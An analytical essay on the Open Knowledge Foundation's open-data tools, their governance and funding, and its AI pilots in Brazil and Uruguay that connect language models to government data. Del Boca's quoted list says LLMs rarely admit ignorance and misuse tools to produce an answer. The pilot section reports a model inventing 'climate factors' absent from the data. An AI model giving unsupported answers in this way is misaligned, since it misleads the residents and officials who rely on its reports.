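Del Boca told OKFN in April 2025 that the technology it builds should not need rewriting in two years or entire teams to maintain it. ODE does not yet meet this standard. Five people worked on it in 2024, and in 2025 OKFN moved it to a different architecture, within about a year of the first stable version. The move may have been a good decision, and a product in development needs more people than a finished one, but software that is simple to use can still be expensive to make.

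Community control has come more slowly than openness. Users have influenced what ODE does, but OKFN could have ignored them. In *A new round of strategic funding to enhance data literacy and accessibility* (January 2025), OKFN promised to develop a governance structure among the communities using ODE. In March 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance still listed a "decentralised governance framework" among the results expected that year.

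### The two field guides

OKFN turned this experience into advice in "Read This Before You Build", published in September 2025. The guide lists eight questions for a team to answer before it builds anything, from "Who are we building this for?" to "Who will maintain it?" It also contains notes on ODE's mistakes, advice on pilots and plain language, and a section on AI. A self-assessment exercise helps teams judge whether they are ready before they write any code. OKFN mainly advises teams to slow down, build smaller and listen more, and it cites the ballpoint pen and the safety pin as models of lasting design.

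The question about maintenance is the most useful of the questions OKFN quotes, because a team that can't answer it has a good reason to stop. But the people doing the assessment usually want to build. MIT GOV/LAB's *Don't Build It*, an earlier guide for civic technology projects, warns that answers to such questions are easy to fake and that most teams will fake them. It tells teams to find out whether people are already trying to do what the software is meant to help them do, and why their attempts fail. A funder could make OKFN's exercise stricter by having someone outside the team review the answers.

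"Who Decides?" followed in December 2025 and is about governance. In the announcement, the Open Knowledge Foundation admitted that some of its own technologies had been "deprecated or abandoned", while others had become digital public goods or moved to other organisations. The announcement doesn't name the abandoned ones or explain what went wrong. An account of three or four failures might have taught other teams more than general advice.

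The second guide also has eight questions, including "Who should have a voice in decisions?" and "Who is your community?" It sets out a five-step process for teams to develop their own governance framework, with obstacles and awkward situations noted at each step. It also gives advice on the roles a community usually needs and includes a template for examining how the project balances power. OKFN doesn't prescribe one model and expects teams to revise theirs as their needs change. It based the guide on field research by Ramya Chandrasekhar and Valérian Guillier of the French research centre CIS. The first guide's credits list Chandrasekhar as a member of OKFN's staff, so the research was not entirely external.

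OKFN claims that governance is what sustains a project. That seems too strong, since its own panel on maintenance complained about money and burnout. Good governance can stop one company from taking over a project or help a group replace a tired maintainer, but it doesn't pay anyone. Participation can also be unequal. *Forms of open source government* describes a way of working, better suited to standards bodies than to software, in which the people who turn up to object end up controlling the decision, though they are usually not the people it affects.

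### Decidim and MOSIP

Two projects from the 2024 summit show how much the meaning of "community" can vary. Decidim is open software that a city can use to collect proposals from residents or let them vote on part of a budget. Barcelona's city council started it in 2016. An association now governs the project, and people who use or develop the software can join and take part in its decisions. Participants also discuss Decidim's future on their own Decidim site.

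This is close to what OKFN recommends, but the association controls only the software. Each city decides what happens to its residents' proposals, so a resident of another city could vote on Decidim's next feature but have no way to make her mayor carry out a popular proposal.

The community is harder to define for MOSIP, the platform for national identity systems. A technology institute in Bangalore developed the software with philanthropic funding, including some from the Gates Foundation. Its "community" could mean the governments that adopt it, the companies that install it or the people whose fingerprints and names go into the registers. These groups want different things. A government that dislikes the developers' plans can fork the software, but citizens can't create their own version of the national register, which they may need to be in to receive a pension.

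MOSIP's defenders have a serious case. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity, which can keep them from opening a bank account or claiming benefits. A poor country that buys a closed identity system may depend on one supplier for decades. The Open Knowledge Foundation's summit programme describes MOSIP as based on open standards, so that countries can customise it and build their own systems. Each country also keeps its own data.

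Critics mostly object to the kind of system that MOSIP makes easier to build. In *Paving a Digital Road to Hell?* (2022), the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice at New York University argued that the World Bank and its partners were promoting digital identity on weak evidence, despite serious risks of exclusion and surveillance. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied what happened when the Indian state of Jharkhand used Aadhaar, the national identity system, to impose stricter identity checks for food rations. Corruption fell, but they estimated that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost their benefits at some point. Aadhaar is not MOSIP, and a country could use MOSIP without making food depend on it. But open code would not have helped those recipients, because the harm came from the rules about what they had to prove.

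For an identity system, community ownership would have to consist mainly of legal rights. People would need ways to correct their records, get services when a fingerprint reader fails and challenge the system in court. These would matter much more than a vote on the software's next feature. Kenya's High Court provided some of this protection in 2020, when it barred the government from collecting DNA and location data for a new identity register and required a proper legal framework before the project went ahead. OKFN's guidance suits projects that people can choose to join, but it is less clear how to apply it where the state makes joining compulsory.

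### Who pays

The initiative's durability depends heavily on one funder. The McGovern Foundation has supported ODE since January 2024 and gave OKFN $395,000 for 2025, out of grants totalling $73.5 million. OKFN also thanks the foundation for supporting both field guides, and announced in its review of 2025 that the foundation would fund work on AI in 2026. If ODE had about 10,000 users by the end of 2025, that year's grant came to roughly $40 per user. The grant also paid for training and pilots, so this isn't the cost of the software alone, but few of the organisations OKFN wants to help could raise $395,000 together.

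OKFN also gets income from individual donations and from data services, which it provides at reduced rates to organisations such as the UN's refugee agency and the World Food Programme. Still, if the McGovern Foundation changed its priorities, ODE would need new funding or users willing to maintain it.

OKFN's most ambitious answer is public funding. It announced a policy report with the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, in *A Call to Treat Open Knowledge as Critical Infrastructure* on 30 November 2026. The two organisations want governments to recognise eligible open knowledge systems as "critical digital infrastructure", and to protect and fund them as they do water or electricity. The immediate reason is that AI companies' programs copy so much from open repositories that they exhaust the resources of the communities running them.

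The proposal grew out of a meeting in Brasília a year earlier. Ávila and Toledo (2026), in *Knowledge as Critical Digital Infrastructure*, reported that participants also wanted companies that use open knowledge as raw material to help pay for it. This seems fair and has a precedent. Since 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation has sold large companies a faster and more reliable feed of Wikipedia's content, which remains free for everyone else. But a small archive has much less bargaining power than Wikipedia, so it would probably need a shared fund or a legal requirement.

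Critical status may also bring obligations. Under the European Union's NIS2 directive, for example, operators of essential services have to manage security risks and report serious incidents. A volunteer archive, unlike a power company, may not have staff for this. Public money would create another kind of dependence, since a government that pays for an encyclopedia may expect some influence over its contents. Ávila and Toledo want both nation states and the communities that own cultural heritage, such as Indigenous peoples, to have authority over it, but they don't explain who would prevail if the two disagreed.

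## The initiative's position on AI

OKFN blames AI companies for exhausting open repositories, but it also spent much of 2026 building AI tools with governments and archives. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because complaints about "AI hype" can mean at least three things: that AI doesn't work, that a given organisation doesn't need it, or that its benefits go to a few companies. A person can believe any one of these and reject the others.

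OKFN clearly makes the claim about companies, and often makes the one about need. On AI's usefulness, it claims only that nobody should rely on a language model's unaided answers for official facts, not that AI is useless.

### From deepfakes to the "hype cycle"

The August 2024 announcement did not discuss AI, but two of the tools at that October's summit, TrACE.AI and the Deepfake Analysis Unit, dealt with it directly. The Deepfake Analysis Unit is an Indian service that examines suspicious audio and video clips, and wanting such protection assumes that AI works well enough to fool people.

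In March 2025 the Open Knowledge Foundation (2025) described how it was adding an AI feature to ODE with help from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The feature was optional and sent OpenAI only information about a table (metadata), not its contents. By July, pilot organisations were preparing to test an AI feature that worked offline. A panel at that month's summit was titled "How to Use AI Without Selling Your Soul (or Data)", which implies that people will use AI and that the danger lies in what they give up. OKFN also included a section on AI in its guide, "Read This Before You Build". The guide's question about whom a team is building for is a good one to ask about a chatbot.

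In an October 2025 talk, a speaker who works on CKAN and ODE said that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, had created a "new hype cycle". OKFN published the talk as *When AI Meets Open Data* (2025). The speaker distinguished "boring" uses of AI, such as translating a portal or suggesting tags for datasets, from the "shiny" prospect of asking a portal questions in ordinary language. The speaker also called AI a powerful tool "capable of remarkable things", so the complaint was about inflated expectations.

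Ávila puts more weight on need. In *Why AI governance starts with data management*, an interview with Liaw, she said everybody seemed "to have forgotten about data". A government whose departments keep disconnected datasets can't give citizens good information, however advanced its AI. She would judge a system by whether it helps people find out if a road is safe or a medicine is available.

### Del Boca's five problems

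Patricio Del Boca is blunter. "We don't trust AI," he wrote on 7 April 2026 in *An Honest Reflection on the Integration of LLMs into Open Data Portals* (2026), OKFN's main technical statement on the subject. He lists five problems:

1. LLMs are not designed to tell the truth.
2. Users can't see which data an answer came from, or reproduce it.
3. LLMs write unreliable database queries. He says commercial models get about half of them wrong, and that specialised systems may reach 80% accuracy.
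4. LLMs are not intelligent and fail at basic arithmetic. His evidence is a screenshot in which a model gave a total of 42 when the right answer was 41.
5. LLMs rarely say "I don't know", and will misuse whatever tools they have to produce an answer.

The points about ability are out of date. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day. They can also add up a column of numbers, especially if they write a short program to do it. LLMs learn by predicting the next word, but that is little guide to what they can do. Even in April, some of OKFN's own community had a more current view than the essay. In the forum thread *Is traceability enough when AI answers questions about open data?*, the data company datHere credits new coding models from November 2025 with a "step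 change". In its system, a model writes a small Python program for each question, and anyone can rerun the program to get the same result.

Del Boca's worries about transparency are much better founded. If a portal gives correct answers 98 times out of 100, a resident still can't tell which two are wrong, and a government may have legal duties about the information it publishes. He proposes using ordinary data engineering to retrieve information and the LLM only to present it. Developers write and test the code that finds the figures, while the model chooses which piece of code to run and puts the result into words.

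Having developers write code for each kind of question beforehand makes the figures predictable, but it limits what a chatbot can answer. OXD Labs' *The questions we didn’t build a screen for* (2026) describes looking up how much Alberta Health Services received in grants in one year. The Canadian province's public table returned 625 rows, ten to a page, without the total, which was $16.56 billion. OXD wrote 12 analytical questions about government funding, and the official search pages could answer one. It hoped an AI assistant could handle questions that nobody had planned for. A chatbot that relies on prewritten code has much the same limitation as those search pages, though one piece of code can cover every town and every year. But OXD found that simply adding up the federal agreements gave a total that was wrong by roughly $300 billion, which is a good reason to have someone who knows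 the data write the calculation.

### Following one question through the Brazilian pilot

Del Boca's design became the basis of one of OKFN's AI Learning Labs, a programme of pilots that the McGovern Foundation funds. OKFN lists four labs, on open data, peace mediation, a climate chatbot and preparing archives for AI. It expects each to produce teaching material that other organisations can reuse. The climate lab, for example, built a chatbot that answers from literature it had approved in advance, and turned the experience into a free course, the Open Knowledge Foundation's *New Course* (2026).

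The open data lab worked with Brazil's Office of the Comptroller General (CGU) and Uruguay's digital government agency, AGESIC. According to the Open Knowledge Foundation's *MCP for Open Data Portals* (2026), each country chose data that people already asked about. Uruguay picked its national energy balance, which covers imports, generation and installed capacity. Brazil picked parliamentary amendments, through which members of Congress direct parts of the federal budget to projects, often in their home regions.

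Both pilots used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting language models to outside tools and data. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *mcp-ckan*, the code behind the project, and the slides by Del Boca and Vázquez (2026), in *IA Trazable para datos públicos*, show how an answer comes about. Suppose a resident of Recife asks how much money from amendments reached her city in 2025:

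1. The chat program passes her question to a language model, together with descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model picks a suitable tool, say one that totals amendments by city and year, and fills in "Recife" and "2025".
3. The MCP server runs the tool, which is ordinary Python code. It selects the matching records and adds them up.
4. The tool returns text for the model to read. It also returns a link to the source, and perhaps a table, for the chat window.
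5. The model writes the answer, and the chat window displays the link and table next to it.

The link and table don't pass through the model, so the model can't garble them. A developer can also make the tool send a message that appears exactly as written.

The source link is the weak point because the developer decides what it points to. The software requires tools to declare that they will supply a source, but the project's sample code uses a single fixed address for the link. If the Recife link leads to the whole amendments dataset, the resident can trace the answer to that dataset but not to individual records, so she still has to find her city's rows and add them up herself.

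The tool can also give a misleading total alongside a correct link. The Brazilian government first commits budget money and pays it out later, so if the tool adds up commitments, the total won't answer the question she asked. Someone at the CGU has to know this and write it into the tool's description.

### What the pilots found

OKFN found that understanding the data took longer than coding. Somebody had to explain what each field meant, which units it used, whether figures were provisional, and whether energy "imports" included electricity that only passed through the country. The team used the partners' frequently asked questions as test cases and rewrote the tool descriptions when answers were wrong.

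In Uruguay, the system mentioned "climate factors" when explaining a change in the energy figures, although the dataset contained nothing about climate. The explanation sounded plausible, and the source link would have made it look better supported than it was. OKFN concluded that traceability alone doesn't make an answer trustworthy. Open Knowledge Nepal, which has added AI to its own data portal, says the same in the forum thread.

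OKFN launched the resulting guide, "Connecting AI to Government Data", on 16 September 2026. According to the announcement, the Open Knowledge Foundation's *New Field Guide* (2026), it contains a "recipe" for running a pilot and a six-step framework for data provenance, the record of where data came from and what was done to it. The aim is to make every answer traceable to the source record. The guide also recommends validating arithmetic and separating facts from interpretation, which would have helped with the climate factors. The surest way to validate a total is to calculate it with a tool and compare the result with the number in the model's final answer, a check that would have caught Del Boca's 42.

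OKFN mentions the "blank chat" problem as one of the experiment's limits. This presumably means that a person facing an empty text box has no idea what the data can answer, whereas a search page at least displays its filters. *Traceable AI Answers for Public Data* (Thaimai, 2026) reports that the audience at the project's final session suggested that portals store sample questions with each dataset, which seems an easy and sensible fix.

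None of OKFN's public accounts of the pilots gives an accuracy score. In June it said that how much "hallucination" remained after its improvements was an open question. It later told the forum that testing had finished and evaluation was under way, but the highlights of the final session contain praise from the partners and no measurements. Del Boca and Vázquez admit that testing is hard because it takes time and expert knowledge. It is still possible, since *OGD4All* (Siebenmann, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a comparable system for geographic government data, one that lets the model write code. Another government would learn much more from even a score on the partners' own questions, with and without the tools, than from a testimonial.

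The missing figures matter because OKFN has since promised users of its public demonstration, *Open Data Chat*, that "every reply is accurate, transparent and verifiable" and never comes from the AI's own knowledge. The climate factors did come from the AI's own knowledge. OKFN may have fixed that fault, but it has published nothing that would justify the word "every". Del Boca had also promised in the essay not to risk the foundation's reputation on false claims.

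OKFN could drop the claim that LLMs are not intelligent without weakening its case for better data and expert review. In the pilots, connecting the model was easy, but documenting the data was slow. Even a much stronger model would need somebody to tell it what counts as an energy import.

### Archives and peacebuilding

Documentation is even harder when the records are on paper. In December 2026 OKFN and AVANCSO, a social science association in Guatemala, published "A Library That Supports Research Into a Collection", a guide for small archives. The lab's material covers 40 years of knowledge from social movements and Indigenous communities. The guide's author, the anthropologist Alejandro Flores-Aguilar, began by trying to make sense of his own growing library.

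The announcement, also titled *New Field Guide* (2026), explains that scanning affects every later step. If the software that turns a scanned page into text misreads a surname, a researcher looking for that person may never find the page. The guide says somebody should check any answer an AI system writes from retrieved passages against those passages and the original pages. It also warns that permission to archive a document doesn't include permission to break it up, recombine it or generate new text from it. For example, a woman who let an archive keep her interview thirty years ago did not agree to have a chatbot summarise it.

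The initiative neither endorses nor rejects AI outright. The archive should decide where a company or program processes its documents, and should be able to keep its documents, metadata and the links between them if it changes model or supplier. A small centre could do most of the preparation without ever buying an AI system, and the scans and index would still be useful.

OKFN took similar questions to The PeaceTech We Want, an online summit on technology for peacebuilding that it held with the PeaceTech Alliance on 19 October 2026. OKFN's website for the summit, *The PeaceTech We Want*, offered a practical conversation "rather than another AI hype panel". The four-hour programme included demonstrations and a roundtable on what a peace negotiator needs to know about AI. So far, the summit has mainly produced records of its sessions. One panel considered a design approach centred on peacebuilders.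 *Can We Design PeaceTech Without Do No Harm and Community Development?* (2026), the PeaceTech Alliance's account, which OKFN republished, describes this approach as a possible direction for future work and not an established framework.

Lena Slachmuijlder of the peacebuilding organisation Search for Common Ground argued on the panel that people may gain a great deal from an AI tool and still have no influence over the company that controls it. For example, AI can help them rehearse a difficult conversation in private and enter the real one with more confidence.

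### Dependence on AI companies

The strongest models run on the servers of a few companies, so a government that pilots a chatbot on its data portal could end up with the dependence on suppliers that The Tech We Want set out to reduce. The Open Knowledge Foundation's answer, in *New Uruguay/OKFN Partnership* (2026), is that its design is "not locked to any single LLM". A government could therefore change models and keep its tools, but it would have to test the answers again because another model might give different answers from the same descriptions.

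OKFN doesn't name the models in its accounts of the pilots. The code's instructions cover testing with Anthropic's Claude Desktop and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, and Uruguay's demonstration ran at an OKFN web address. Gustavo Suárez of AGESIC told the final session that his agency was trying "various LLMs" and that the challenge was to make token consumption sustainable. AI companies usually charge by the token, a small piece of text, so a service costs more to run as people use it more. These charges could easily use up the money a council saves by avoiding Kubernetes. Open Knowledge Nepal limits each user to 20 questions a day, partly to control these costs.

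Two days after the final session, OKFN announced a partnership with GreenPT, a European AI provider. GreenPT now powers the public demonstration, which uses data on international aid. According to the Open Knowledge Foundation's *Open Knowledge and GreenPT Partner to Advance Sustainable AI* (2026), the partnership includes shared credits for GreenPT's services and aims to help communities use AI without "surrendering their data to Big Tech". It gives communities another supplier, one with a stated commitment to privacy, but does not end their dependence on suppliers. Shared credits can also work much like the pre-sales that Del Boca objects to.

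GreenPT runs smaller models in data centres powered by renewable energy. It says these centres use 1.25 units of electricity for each unit that reaches the computers, against a global average of 1.54. The same computing would therefore take about 19% less electricity than in an average data centre. But a search filter could answer many portal questions without an LLM, probably with far less electricity. GreenPT shows users the carbon impact of each prompt, so OKFN could easily publish the environmental measurements that The Tech We Want has lacked so far.

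Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, change the argument more than GreenPT does. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Release*, shows one of them, the Chinese model Qwen 3.8 27B, running on his own computer and answering a question about a database. It counted 200 code repositories and 1,889 releases using a correct query, which the user could inspect. This was one easy question, but OKFN's design also requires little of a model, which mostly has to choose a tool and phrase a result. The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest closed ones, but that hardly matters for choosing among a dozen tools. A council with suitable hardware could keep its copy for years, and no supplier could withdraw it or raise the price.

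An open-weights model isn't fully open, because its developer may not disclose the training data or code. The Open Knowledge Foundation hasn't settled how much this matters. Its *Attribution, Commons and Open Source AI* (2026) announced a November session on whether distinguishing open weights from open source AI "actually helps".

Even with local models, the documentation that officials in Brazil and Uruguay wrote could make the largest companies' products more useful, because MCP servers can work with commercial assistants as well as with a government's own chat page. Citizens would benefit, but they might never visit the official portal. OKFN cites research in which over 30% of answers from leading consumer AI tools named no source, and 72% of the citations in the rest were inaccurate. It is now proposing a standard citation format for AI tools. If the companies adopted it, people could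 at least see which government dataset an answer came from.
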